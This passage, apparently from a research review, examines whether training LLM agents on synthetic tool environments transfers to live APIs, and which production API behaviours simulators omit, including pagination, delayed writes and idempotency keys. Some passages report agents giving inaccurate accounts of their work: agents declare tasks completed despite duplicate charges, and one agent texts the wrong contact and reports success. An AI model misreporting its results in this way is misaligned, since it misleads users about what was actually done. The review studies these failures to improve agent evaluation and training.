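The tools in SynthAPI and ScaleEnv are synthetic. *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 373 working tools, most of them public APIs for finance, medicine, biology and academic publishing, along with web search and code execution. An agent first calls the tools to collect facts about a topic, such as a cancer drug. A language model then writes a question that those facts answer, which guarantees that the tools can find the answer. The tools only retrieve or process information, so the agent never changes anyone's data.

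The study's best-known result compares diversity with quantity. Chen and colleagues widened the tools from one domain to four while keeping the training set at 12,000 trajectories. Separately, they increased a set of web-research tasks, which used only search and browsing, from 12,000 trajectories to 48,000. The model trained on the four-domain set scored higher on nearly every benchmark, with a quarter of the data.

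That comparison changes the type of task as well as the number of tools. A cleaner one comes from combining two of their other experiments, which start from finance and vary either the amount of data or both the data and the tools. These are unweighted averages of the ten benchmark scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, which averaged 14.2 before training:

| Tools | 12,000 trajectories | 48,000 trajectories |
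|---|---|---|
| Finance and general (174) | 21.9 | 27.0 |
| All four domains and general (373) | 29.9 | 31.8 |

With 12,000 trajectories, adding the other three domains gained 8.0 points. Quadrupling the finance data gained 5.1 points, partly because each task comes with its own selection of 15 to 50 tools, so more tasks also mean more varied candidate sets. Quadrupling the web-research data, which always had the same two tools, gained only 1.1 points.

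The trajectory counts may also overstate how much data the models saw. Chen and colleagues trained for 300 steps with a batch size of 64. If each item in a batch is one trajectory, every model saw 19,200 trajectories, less than half of the larger sets. In that case the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of training on 48,000.

The benchmarks also aren't as separate from the training data as the paper suggests. Some of the gain from new domains comes from their relevance to the tests, which include medical records as well as finance. The model that writes the questions is also given example questions from existing benchmarks, including GAIA, BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam, three of the nine classed as unfamiliar in the study. Scores improved less on the tests with the least familiar tools. On Toolathlon, which uses 604 tools in 32 applications, widening the range of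 tools at 12,000 trajectories raised the score from 0.9% to 2.9%.

Training on a narrow range of tasks can make a model worse at others. Training WebExplorer-8B for web research raised its score on GAIA from 22.4% to 50.0% but lowered its score on a benchmark of medical-record tasks from 38.4% to 17.8%. Like the models trained on ToolACE, it seems to have learned a routine that interfered with other kinds of tasks.

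Reinforcement learning helped in every case Chen and colleagues tested, but there is no clear sign that it helped more when the data were more diverse. They argue that it amplifies the benefit of diversity, because it added 4.6 points on average with one domain and 5.6 with four. But it added only 3.5 with two domains and 4.4 with three. The figure for four domains comes from a single model, and the gain among the one-domain models ranged from 3.3 to 6.5.

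### Where the three studies agree

| | SynthAPI | ScaleEnv | DIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Synthetic, read and write | Synthetic, read and write | Real, read only |
| Varied | 8 to 64 apps, plus tasks and databases | 2 to 16 domains | 1 to 4 domains |
| Fixed in the main comparison | Total tasks, at several budgets | 1,024 tasks | 12,000 trajectories |
| Training | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Supervised, then reinforcement learning |

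In all three studies, spreading tasks over more services improved results on tools the model hadn't seen, provided there were enough tasks. The agreement is more convincing because the studies differ in their tools, training methods and benchmarks. The gain that Wang and colleagues found between 10 and 526 environments also supports it. But the gains shrink as diversity increases. In the DIVE experiment with 12,000 trajectories, the second domain added 4.8 points, the third 1.7 and the fourth 1.5. In SynthAPI's law for the 9B model, each doubling of the number of apps raises the ceiling by less than the one before.

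The studies disagree on whether diversity always beats quantity. Only SynthAPI varied both over a wide range, and in its results, using a few apps worked better than using many when the budget was small. SynthAPI is also the only study that isolated the effect of new databases, so the finding that repeating an instruction over several databases can be better than writing new instructions comes from a single generator.

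None of the studies shows which feature of a new service helps. A new app or domain brings a new subject, new tool names, new data structures and new sequences of calls all at once. A developer could separate these by keeping the same 64 apps and tasks and varying only the parameter names, error messages and date formats. If that alone improved results on unseen tools, developers could add diversity with much less work than building new apps.

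## What counts as transfer, and the evidence for it

Transfer is performance gained on tools or services that training didn't include, so a claim of transfer depends on how the test differs from training. All three studies of diversity tested their models on unseen tools, but "unseen" can mean a new app from the same generator, a simulated airline built by other researchers, or GitHub's real servers.

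### Six tests, from a new request to a changed service

Suppose a developer trains an agent only on the simulated shop. Each of these tests would rule out one way the agent could succeed without having learned to use APIs in general:

| Test | Example | Success rules out | Success could still come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| New request | Return a different item to the same shop | Memorised trajectories | Memorised tools |
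| New tool | Use a gift-card endpoint left out of training | Memorised schemas | Knowledge of how shops work |
| New domain | Renew a loan at a simulated library | Skill limited to shops | Habits of the generator that wrote both |
| New benchmark | Change a flight in a simulation by other developers | Habits of one generator | Simplifications that simulations share, or training data that resembles the benchmark |
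| Live service | Change a flight through an airline's real API | Dependence on simulated responses | A copy of that API in the training data |
| Live service, months later | Repeat the test after the airline has updated its API | Dependence on one version | Updates that happened to be small |

The order is only a guide, because a live test can use tools the agent saw in training. If the training data included a simulated copy of GitHub, success on the real GitHub shows that the agent can handle real responses, but not that it can learn an unfamiliar API.

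### Why a gain in simulation may not carry over

The gap that Liu and colleagues define, *G*(π), is an agent's score in simulation minus its score on the same measure in reality. If π₀ is the model before training and π₁ the model after it, then

real gain = simulated gain − [*G*(π₁) − *G*(π₀)]

A gain in simulation carries over fully only if training doesn't widen the gap between the agent's simulated and real scores. Suppose training raises an agent's simulated score from 40% to 50%, and its real score starts at 30%. If the agent has come to rely on the simulator's tidy error messages and its real score rises only to 32%, the gap grows from 10 points to 18, and eight of the ten points gained exist only in the simulation. Training can also narrow the gap, for example by teaching the agent to keep trying after an error, which may matter more on real services.

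To measure the change in the gap, researchers would have to test both models in both settings. Most studies report only simulated scores.

### Results on simulated benchmarks

The training tasks least like the tests are in *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which turns programming puzzles into environments. In one puzzle, the agent has to find the number closest to *K* in a sorted list. Instead of writing code, it uses one tool that returns *K* and the length of the list, another that returns the number at a given position, and a third that submits the answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

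Du and colleagues checked that an agent could solve each puzzle with its tools by having a language model write ten programs that call those tools. They kept an environment if at least one program passed every test, then kept only the tasks that need 10 to 256 calls and that untrained Qwen2.5-32B solved at most once in four attempts. This left about 80,000 tasks in 13,000 environments, with an average of 44 steps per task.

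Reinforcement learning on the puzzles raised Qwen2.5-32B's average score on the two domains of τ-bench from 34.1% to 42.8%, and its τ²-bench score from 24.7% to 30.7%. Practice with similar tools can't explain these gains, because searching a list has nothing to do with changing a flight. The gains may also not be specific to tool use, since the model improved on logic puzzles, from 24.2% to 29.0%, and on household tasks in a text-based game, from 66.8% to 80.8%. In an example from that game, the trained model plans before acting and the original doesn't, though both choose the same first action. Better planning would help with real APIs too, but it is a more general skill than using them.

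SynthAgent, the framework in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, uses a language model to simulate both the tools and the user. It generated 15,096 tasks, each with about four tools of its own. The requests leave out important details, such as the version of the software a company has just installed, so that the agent has to ask for them. Training also included about 4,000 maths and search problems.

SimSAT doesn't run any tool code either. It generates APIs and tasks from a list of domains, then has a teacher model solve the tasks while a language model tracks the state. Its large gains on AppWorld, described above, were on apps that are also simulated.

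In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) trained four models on 20 running MCP servers with 343 tools. The researchers wrote the servers and ran them on their own machines with no outside service behind them, though they call these environments "live". Before generating a request, the pipeline looks up which accounts or devices exist on the server, so that the request doesn't refer to invented ones. All four models improved, by 3.5 to 6.8 points on τ²-bench and by 0.1 to 10.2 points on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard (BFCL).

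Two other projects base their environments on online material. For *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one agent search for documentation, a second write the database and tools, and a third test them and report errors. This produced 85 environments with 842 tools, which they used to generate 2,575 training conversations. The pipeline also rewrites each request to sound less like a list of instructions, for example by replacing an order number with "the one I just mentioned".

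*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is larger, with 1,978 environments and 19,822 tools. Its themes come from tool documentation, product specifications and a public directory of MCP servers. An agent collected data from the web to fill each database. The models first imitated 40,000 trajectories from a stronger ByteDance model, then trained with reinforcement learning. A diagnostic agent then looked for environments where the model did badly and generated more tasks for those environments.

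Four of these projects trained Qwen3-8B. The table gives its percentage scores before and after training:

| Training | BFCL, multi-turn | τ²-bench airline | τ²-bench retail | τ²-bench telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvFactory | 41.3 → 49.0 | 32.0 → 44.0 | 43.0 → 43.9 | 21.9 → 13.2 |
| Agent-World | 35.4 → 44.5 | 26.5 → 40.0 | 34.0 → 72.8 | 18.0 → 50.9 |
| SynthAgent | 28.1 → 42.6 | 15.0 → 34.5 | 32.5 → 57.2 | 8.8 → 38.2 |
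| 20 running MCP servers | 26.0 → 26.9 | 24.0 → 30.0 | 28.9 → 34.2 | 24.6 → 23.7 |

The "before" scores on BFCL range from 26.0% to 41.3%, even though every row uses the same model. Likely reasons include differences in prompts, benchmark versions and whether the model could reason before answering. On τ²-bench, the model that played the customer also differed. SynthAgent's gain of 14.5 points on BFCL is nearly twice EnvFactory's, but its final score is only slightly above EnvFactory's starting score. Gains from different papers therefore can't be ranked, and a better prompt might also have produced part of a large gain.

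### Which tests reached live services

Some of these projects also used benchmarks with real MCP servers. Xu and colleagues tested EnvFactory on MCP-Atlas, which runs on 36 live servers, and compared it with models from two of the projects described earlier, Agent World Model and EnvScaler. The published pass rates all fit a set of 291 tasks, which makes it possible to work out the number each model solved:

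| Model | Training | BFCL, multi-turn | MCP-Atlas | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 33.50% | 4.12% | 12 |
| | Agent World Model | 40.75% | 4.47% | 13 |
| | EnvScaler | 45.00% | 9.97% | 29 |
| | EnvFactory | 48.50% | 9.97% | 29 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 41.25% | 5.15% | 15 |
| | Agent World Model | 42.25% | 6.19% | 18 |
| | EnvScaler | 51.88% | 9.62% | 28 |
| | EnvFactory | 49.00% | 13.75% | 40 |

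This is the best evidence here that synthetic training can help on real servers. EnvFactory's rise from 15 solved tasks to 40 is too large to be chance, and EnvScaler's models improved as well. But simulated scores predict the size of the live gain poorly. At the 4B size, Agent World Model gained more than seven points on BFCL but solved only one more live task. At 8B, EnvScaler did better than EnvFactory on BFCL and worse on MCP-Atlas, though the 12-task difference on MCP-Atlas could be chance. Even the best of these models failed on more than 85% of the live tasks.

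Dong and colleagues used MCP-Mark, which has separate tasks for five MCP servers. These are the scores for Qwen3-14B before and after Agent-World's training, along with the highest score of any larger model in their comparison, from April 2026:

| Server | Before | After | Best larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 3.3% | 16.6% | 60.0% |
| GitHub | 4.4% | 4.4% | 47.8% |
| Notion | 0.0% | 3.6% | 53.6% |
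| Playwright (web browser) | 0.0% | 4.0% | 40.0% |
| Postgres (database) | 9.5% | 38.1% | 81.0% |
| Average | 3.4% | 13.3% | 54.7% |

Most of the gain comes from Postgres and the file system, which testers can run on their own machines. The model barely improved on GitHub and Notion, which are commercial online services and closer to the production APIs that agents have to use. The task counts are small, since a score of 4.4% is what one solved task out of 23 would give. Still, the average, which nearly quadrupled, overstates how well the training carried over to online services.

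Web search is another live test, but learning to use one search tool doesn't show that a model can use APIs in general. In the fourth version of BFCL, Agent-World's 8B model improved on web search from 7.0% to 47.0%. Its overall score rose from 40.4% to 51.4%. The published averages are consistent with a 20% weight for web search, so web search accounts for about eight of the eleven points gained. The models in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* also used Google's search API in three benchmarks.

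None of these projects retested the same live services months later. Guo and colleagues came closest when they reran ToolLLaMA on RapidAPI, but the effect of changed services there can't be separated from that of an erratic grader.

### What frontier developers report

The larger models do much better on live servers, and their developers also use synthetic data. According to *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, technical reports on Qwen3, LongCat, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax M2 consistently show that synthetic data forms the core of these models' reinforcement learning for agents. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 36.7% on MCP-Mark, so heavy use of synthetic data is compatible with moderate success on real servers.

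It doesn't show how much the synthetic data contributed. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* adds that these developers haven't released their synthetic datasets or described in detail how they made them. The models are also far larger than those in the experiments above, so size alone could account for much of their lead.

In the same comparison, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored almost the same on the simulated τ²-bench, 80.2% and 80.3%, but GPT-5.2 scored 53.1% on MCP-Mark, 16 points more than DeepSeek-V3.2. This shows that a simulated benchmark can miss large differences between models, but it doesn't measure the gap between simulation and reality, because the two benchmarks set different tasks.

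The developers' use of synthetic data also affects the baselines. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* cites Qwen's report that Qwen3-32B had already been trained on synthetic tools with reinforcement learning. If the smaller Qwen3 models had similar training, "before training" in the tables above means before additional training, and the gains don't measure the total effect of synthetic tools.

### Other explanations for the gains

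Learning to write calls in the right format seems to explain little of EnvFactory's improvement. BFCL's single-turn tasks mainly test whether a model can choose a tool and write a valid call, and training raised Qwen3-8B's score on them only from 84.3% to 86.0%. It gained far more on multi-turn tasks. Du and colleagues also trained a model to imitate correct sequences of calls produced by programs, which teaches the format without practice in exploring. That model's τ-bench score rose by 2.8 points on airline tasks but fell by 11.3 points on retail tasks.

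Practice in reasoning is harder to rule out. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* includes a useful control, in which Qwen3-8B trained only on the maths and search problems and never used the synthetic tools:

| Training data | BFCL, multi-turn | τ²-bench, mean of three domains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 18.8% |
| Maths and search only | 37.9% | 28.8% |
| With synthetic tools, but complete instructions | 39.1% | 28.7% |
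| With synthetic tools and missing details | 42.6% | 43.3% |

Maths and search account for 9.8 of the 14.5 points gained on BFCL, and about 10 of the 24.5 on τ²-bench. When the requests contained all the details, adding synthetic tools made almost no difference. Most of the tools' benefit on τ²-bench apparently came from practice in asking the user for information, which that benchmark requires. This practice would be useful with real users but may not help when the difficulty lies in the API.

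The student may also have learned from a stronger teacher, with the environments mainly supplying examples. Du and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen2.5-32B to imitate a stronger model's solutions to the same puzzles. Which method transferred better depended on the benchmark. Imitation gained 12.4 points on τ-bench, compared with 8.7 for reinforcement learning, but lost 1.5 points on τ²-bench, where reinforcement learning gained 6.0.

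CodeGym's main result avoids this problem because the reward depends only on the answer, but the results from the two projects tested on live MCP servers don't. In EnvFactory, imitation came first and accounts for 9 of the 8B model's 25 extra solved tasks on MCP-Atlas. Reinforcement learning added the other 16, but its reward depended partly on matching reference calls from recorded trajectories. When Xu and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, the 8B model gained only 3.1 points on BFCL and lost 3.3 on τ²-bench. In Agent-World, training on the ByteDance model's trajectories came before any reinforcement learning. Two later rounds of diagnosis and practice raised the 14B model's Postgres score from 29.5% to 38.1%, so at least that part of the gain came after the imitation stage.

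The evidence from the 20 running MCP servers is mixed. Abdelaziz and colleagues found that imitation alone lowered the τ²-bench scores of three of their four models, while reinforcement learning on the same data raised all four, which suggests that copying the teacher wasn't enough. They also tried a different teacher and describe the difference in results as "within noise". That description fits the τ²-bench results, but Qwen3-4B's BFCL score fell from 29.0% to 22.6% with the new teacher, losing more than half of its original gain.

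Generated tools may resemble the tools in the test. The subjects of BFCL's multi-turn tasks include trading, vehicle control and social media, and the 20 servers include one for each of these. Abdelaziz and colleagues also generated conversations in which a necessary tool is missing, and BFCL has a category for that situation. One of their models, Granite-4.1-8B, gained 6.5 points in this category but lost points in the other three, so its overall score hardly changed.

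The telecom tasks in τ²-bench are a rough check on whether transfer depends on the test tasks resembling the training domains. EnvFactory's seven domains don't include telecoms. Its 8B model improved by 12 points on airline tasks, but all three of its models got worse on telecom tasks. The 20 servers don't include a telecom company either, yet training on them raised the telecom scores of three of four models. EnvFactory's losses may not be due only to subject matter, because in telecom tasks the user can also call tools and the agent has to give the user instructions.

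Finally, a model may have seen the benchmark before. Contamination of the base model affects its scores both before and after training, so it doesn't by itself produce a gain, although training might help the model use what it remembers. If the teacher or the generator has seen the benchmark, it may produce similar tasks without anyone noticing, and the student then trains on them. Live data with changing answers protects against memorisation, but not against practice on similar tasks.

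### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

A cleaner experiment would train two copies of the same base model, one on the synthetic tools and the other on maths and search problems for the same amount of computing time. If the first copy learned from a teacher's solutions, the second would learn from the same teacher. Both would be tested with the same prompt, reasoning mode, tool interface and simulated user. Any difference between them would then be unlikely to come from the teacher or from general practice in reasoning. Repeating each training run several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

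The test APIs should be newer than the base model, the teacher and the generator, and the developers should remove any training environment that closely resembles a test API. Each API would need a simulated version as well as the live one, so that the same tasks could measure the gap between the two before and after training. Researchers would need about 700 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%, if they treated the results as independent samples. This is far more than MCP-Atlas or MCP-Mark provided in the studies above.

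The researchers could then repeat the live tests six months later. They would need to retest the base model on the same days, because an outage or a harder version of an API would lower the base model's score too.

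## Properties of production APIs that synthetic endpoints omit

In most generated environments, the user is already signed in, every response arrives at once and nobody else changes the data. Production services are rarely so convenient, which is one reason a gain in simulation may shrink on live servers. The properties that simulators tend to leave out fall into five groups:

| Group | Property | What the agent must do |
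|---|---|---|
| Access | Expiring credentials | Renew access or ask the user to sign in again, then resume the task |
| | Permission scopes | Report the missing permission and not look for a way round it |
| Traffic | Rate limits and outages | Wait, then retry |
| | Quotas and cost | Avoid wasteful calls |
| Data | Pagination | Fetch every page, or say that the answer is partial |
| | Large or inconsistent payloads | Pick out the relevant fields and ignore the rest |
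| Time | Asynchronous jobs | Keep the job's identifier and check until the job finishes |
| | Delayed consistency | Not take a missing record as proof that a write failed |
| Effects | Irreversible writes | Confirm the target before the call |
| | Partial success | Redo only the parts that failed |
| | Duplicates on retry | Find out what happened, or retry in a way that can't repeat the effect |

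### Access and traffic

Production services usually identify a caller by an access token, which often expires after a set time. Once it expires, even a correctly formed call returns an error. The host can often renew the token without involving the model. If it can't, the agent has to ask the user to sign in again, then continue without repeating the calls that already succeeded. Agent World Model leaves this out because its users are always logged in.

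A token also has scopes, which are the operations it permits. An agent with read-only access to the shop can look up an order but not cancel it. Some services respond "not found" instead of "forbidden" to avoid revealing that a private record exists, and an agent may then wrongly tell the user that the order doesn't exist. The 20 servers that Abdelaziz and colleagues generated include a file system with permissions, which gives agents some practice with refusals.

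Rate limits cap the number of calls in a given period. A service typically refuses calls over the limit with HTTP status code 429, often including the time to wait. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) added such refusals, outages and a renamed field to a set of simulated services. These faults led recent models to repeat a write in only 0.4% of episodes, so models seem to cope well when the response clearly identifies the error.

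MirrorAPI, the simulator trained on recordings of real services, could not have learned such failures, because the only failed calls in its training data had bad parameters. Guo and colleagues also tried each failing request up to three times, so a service that was briefly unavailable either appears to have worked or doesn't appear at all.

Calls in a simulator also carry no charge or penalty for the agent unless the reward includes one. Abdelaziz and colleagues penalise an agent that exceeds a budget of calls. In their example setting, the budget is the number of calls in the reference solution plus half that number, rounded up, so a task with four reference calls allows six. In their research agenda on simulation and reality, Liu and colleagues propose going further, with redundant tools that differ in fees and delays, so that the agent has to choose the cheaper one.

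### A search that returns 100 of 237 records

Suppose a shop's accountant asks an agent how much customers owe on unpaid invoices. There are 237 of these invoices, and the service returns at most 100 per call:

```json
{
  "data": ["(100 invoices)"],
  "has_more": true,
  "next_cursor": "inv_0100"
}
```

If there are 237 invoices and the API returns 100 per page, the agent has to make three calls, sending the cursor from each response with the next call. If it stops after the first page, it reports on only 42% of the invoices, and the total will still look plausible. The first page may also be unrepresentative, because a list that starts with the newest invoices leaves the ones that have been overdue longest for later pages.

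Training can easily fail to penalize an agent for ignoring `has_more`. If every generated database holds fewer than 100 invoices, the first page always contains all of them. SynthAPI, the generator by Szot and colleagues, lets developers add irrelevant records to a database, but these create more pages only if the tools limit how many results each call returns.

Real agents sometimes stop after the first part of a result. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) examines logs from an MCP program that sits between coding agents and seven online services and shortens long responses. More than a quarter of the requests for code changes under review returned over 8,000 tokens, yet no agent in these logs ever asked for the second part of a shortened response. In two other collections of logs, some agents did ask. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), a study of simulated office work,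 the search tools return at most five results and their descriptions say so. A model that received five calendar events still assumed that there were no others.

An agent sometimes can't tell whether the results it receives are complete. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that the list endpoints of Stripe and GitHub both indicate whether more records exist, but a tool built on top of an API can drop this information, as one Stripe tool does. The researchers had a language model examine the source code of 418 lookup tools. Among the MCP and toolkit tools that limit their results, about two in five give no sign that more records exist. In five agent benchmarks, including τ-bench and AppWorld, none of the tools that limit their results gives any sign. MCP also has no standard field for marking the result of a tool call as partial.

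Zhao and colleagues also isolated the effect of this sign. In one of their 16 tasks, a user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and two reservations match. Cancelling without asking is a mistake, since the agent can't know which one she means. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent went ahead, averaged over the tasks:

| What the search returned | 36 earlier models | Three newest models |
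|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80 | 96–100 |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79 | 93–100 |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3–14 |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54 | 0 |
| Both records | 20 | 0 |

The newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, always looked up the other record when the response included it in the count of matches. The note also made them cautious when there was only one match, which a user might find annoying. When nothing in the response indicated another record, they went ahead about as often as when there wasn't one. One of the earlier models was not tested on the version with the note.

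### Jobs and records that take time

Some operations, such as deploying a new version of a website, take minutes. The service returns a job identifier and a status such as "accepted", and the agent has to check the job later. An agent that immediately tells the user the website has been updated may be wrong.

In generated code, a completed write is normally visible at once, but a real search index may take seconds or minutes to show it. An agent that creates a support ticket, searches for it and finds nothing may create a duplicate.

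Li simulated delayed updates with a ticket search that lags by 120 seconds and a social network whose list of posts lags by 180 seconds. When a write succeeded but its confirmation was lost, agents that checked before retrying created a duplicate in 13.4% of cases if the check returned outdated data, compared with 0.8% if the data was current.

### A payment that times out

Suppose the agent charges a customer $54.04 for a water bottle. The payment service charges the card, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives, and the agent sees only a timeout. It sends the same call again. The service treats this as a new request and charges the card again, so the customer pays $108.08 in total.

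Payment services prevent duplicate charges with an idempotency key, an identifier that the client sends with a write. Li's simulated billing service follows Stripe's rules. If a request repeats a key with the same parameters, the service returns the original charge instead of making another. If the parameters differ, it rejects the request. The agent could send the key `charge-W2890441` with both its first call and the retry. A key added only to the retry doesn't help, because the service can't link the retry to the first charge.

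A timeout doesn't tell the agent whether the charge went through. The number of charges the customer ends up with depends on what happened and on what the agent does next:

| First request | Retry without a key | Check, then retry if there is no charge | Retry with the original key | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never arrived | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Succeeded, but the confirmation was lost | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
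| Still being processed | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Checking for an existing charge before retrying prevents a double payment when the charge is already visible. If the first request is still being processed, the agent finds no charge and resends the request, and both go through. Li proves that no amount of checking can avoid this. An agent that always completes the payment when the first request never arrived must eventually resend it. If the first request is merely delayed beyond that point, the agent sees the same thing as if it had never arrived, so it resends the request and the customer pays twice. Waiting longer helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay.

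Li measured how often this happens with nine recent models in six simulated services, including billing, email and deployment. The instructions told the agents to carry out each action exactly once. These are the percentages of episodes with a duplicate for the six strongest models together:

| What went wrong | Duplicates |
|---|---|
| The write succeeded, but the agent saw a timeout | 0.5% |
| The write succeeded, but the agent saw a server error | 8% |
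| The request was still being processed | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

The strongest models nearly always handle a lost confirmation well because they check before retrying. Two weaker models made duplicates in 18% of those episodes. Li chose which requests to delay and by how long, so the 56% doesn't estimate how often production agents make duplicates. It does show that checking before retrying, which protects the agent when a confirmation is lost, can fail in another situation that looks identical.

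Changing the interface had a much larger effect than changing the model in situations that checking couldn't resolve. When Li let every write accept a key, four models attached one in 98% of episodes with a fault, and the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries of delayed requests that reused the original key created a duplicate, compared with 68% of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key.

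Agents can still pick the wrong key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and an invalid one, and varied only the description of the invalid key. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid one was described as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra made no mistakes. The test covers only four software tasks. A training environment with one clearly labelled key would not expose this weakness.

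Many client programs retry failed requests automatically, before the model sees an error, so a request can be repeated even when the model is careful not to retry it. When Li added such retries, the share of episodes in which the agent performed every action exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

A batch call can fail partway. If a call to add ten records times out after five, the agent should send only the missing five. The pipeline that Abdelaziz and colleagues use to generate training conversations allows for partial success. After an outright failure, its options are to correct the parameters, try another tool or give up, but not to check whether the failed call took effect.

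Their efficiency penalty could discourage such a check. For a task with one reference call, the budget is two calls. If the charge request times out and the agent looks for the charge before sending it again, the agent has made three calls, one over the budget. Developers who add timeouts to an environment like this would also have to adjust the reward.

Agents don't seem to take more care when a write is irreversible. After an unclear failure, the models in Li's study repeated irreversible writes, such as emails, without checking in 9.6% of episodes, and reversible ones in 6.3%. The difference could be due to chance. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so the user may not find out about the duplicate.

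### Eight complications in one test

*Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026), by researchers at Amazon and three universities, tests awkward API behaviour most broadly. The researchers wrote 86 working functions in seven domains and 300 conversations that require 3,525 calls. They then added eight types of complication, four in what the agent reads before a call and four in what it gets back.

Before a call, an agent may face unusual format rules, functions that are easy to confuse, required sequences of calls, and missing details such as units. The response may contain a distracting notice, irrelevant material such as advertisements, an error with a hint about a workaround, or a complete system failure. The researchers used a language model to identify the functions most likely to have each complication in practice, then changed the code to add it. This makes the combinations plausible but doesn't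 show how common they are.

The researchers tested ten models from 2025 or earlier. For four of the types, they added one complication at a time to an otherwise correct conversation and measured the percentage of correct calls:

| Complication | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual format rules | 66.3 | 58.5 |
| Functions that are easy to confuse | 48.0 | 43.4 |
| Distracting notices | 75.3 | 73.4 |
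| Irrelevant material | 59.8 | 47.0 |

Irrelevant material hurt performance the most. In one example, a user asks for recipes that take under 20 minutes, and the agent lists the right ones. When the user then asks for details of the fifth and seventh, the agent fetches two sponsored recipes that it had left out of the list.

The paper reports this drop as 27.3%, apparently by dividing the 12.8 lost points by the lower score. Measured against the original score, the drop is 21%. The paper also reports an average drop of 34.3% and a maximum of 63.2% when complications accumulated over a conversation. If the researchers calculated these the same way, the models lost about 26% of their original scores on average and 39% at most.

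Seven of the models were also scored from 1 to 5 on how they handled errors. They averaged 3.72 for complete failures and 2.77 for errors that hinted at a workaround. In one of the worst cases, a user asks the agent to text the last person who messaged them. The agent's request to list ten messages fails with an error indicating that recent ones are available. The agent could then request fewer messages, but it texts the first person in the user's contacts and reports success.

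Newer models would probably score higher. The test also leaves out much of the inventory, since none of its eight types covers expired credentials, pagination, delayed writes or duplicates.

### What generated code can reproduce

Some of these properties depend only on the call and the stored data, which makes them easy to simulate. Others depend on things that a simulator doesn't normally have:

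| Depends on | Examples | What a simulator needs | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call and stored data | Scopes, rate limits, pages, advertisements, half-finished batches | A rule or a changed response | *Beyond Perfect APIs* for advertisements, Li for rate limits and batches |
| Elapsed time | Expiring tokens, slow jobs, lagging searches | A clock | Li, for lagging searches and delayed requests |
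| Other users | A book that someone else reserves, a customer with the same name | Other people's activity or data | Zhao and colleagues, for customers with the same name |
| Real consequences | Fees, double charges, emails sent in error | A record of every effect, and a reward that counts it | Li, for duplicates |

Most properties in the first row take a few lines of code to simulate. For instance, the program can simulate a lost confirmation by saving the charge and returning a timeout. Li's tests and those in *Beyond Perfect APIs* already include many of these faults, and the same designs could be used for training.

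Time is harder to simulate accurately. Li's simulator has a clock that the agent can move forward with a `wait` tool, so an hour's delay takes no computing time. But someone has to choose the delays. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, a program that waited two minutes before checking got the correct outcome in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait got it in only 84%. An agent trained with the 90-second delay could learn that two minutes is enough, which is true only because of the delay chosen for the simulator.

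Other users are awkward to include in reinforcement learning because each attempt at a task needs its own copy of the state. Developers could script the other users, for example by having someone reserve a library book between the agent's `find_loans` and `renew_loan` calls, but the same event would have to occur in every attempt. Developers would need data from real services to know how often and when such conflicts happen.

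In a simulation, an agent's mistakes have consequences only if the reward accounts for them. A checker that compares the final database with the correct one may miss a double charge that the agent later refunded. Li's checker counts every charge made during the episode, including refunded ones. Developers also have to decide how much worse a double charge is than an unpaid order, which differs between businesses.

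### Whether careful reading would be enough

Developers might reasonably hope to avoid simulating all of this, because an agent that reads every response carefully should notice an expired token, a waiting time or a `has_more` flag the first time it meets one. Some results support this. Li's agents rarely repeated a write after a clear error. In the reservation tasks, the open model gpt-oss-120b looked up the second record in fewer than 10% of runs with little reasoning and in more than 90% with a lot.

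But models don't always act correctly on what they notice. Most of the earlier models Zhao and colleagues tested could report the count of two when asked about it separately, yet most of those still went ahead in at least a quarter of runs.

Careful reading of responses can't prevent duplicates when the network delivers a request twice, because the agent sees an ordinary success message. GPT-6 Astra ended up with duplicates in 74% of these episodes, and the much weaker GPT-5.4 mini did in 75%. The only protection was an idempotency key sent with the first call.

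The same problem affects lookups. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code to τ-bench's shop, whose lookup tool returns only the first match. When the first match was the wrong customer, 13 earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest did so in about a fifth. A redesigned tool that required the customer's street before returning an account prevented the error, provided the customer knew the street and answered truthfully.

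Checking whether a write succeeded can mislead an agent. In Li's tests, agents created duplicates in 28% to 31% of episodes when they could check a write, but in 13% when they couldn't. Agents that could check trusted a list that didn't yet show the write, while those that couldn't usually asked a human operator.

An agent also has to learn to read responses carefully. If the first page of results is always complete and every write is visible immediately, reinforcement learning does not reward the agent for checking for a pagination cursor or doubting an empty search result. Developers therefore need the inventory of omitted properties to decide what the training responses should contain, even if they hope the agent will learn something more general from them.

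## Incomplete and misleading API documentation

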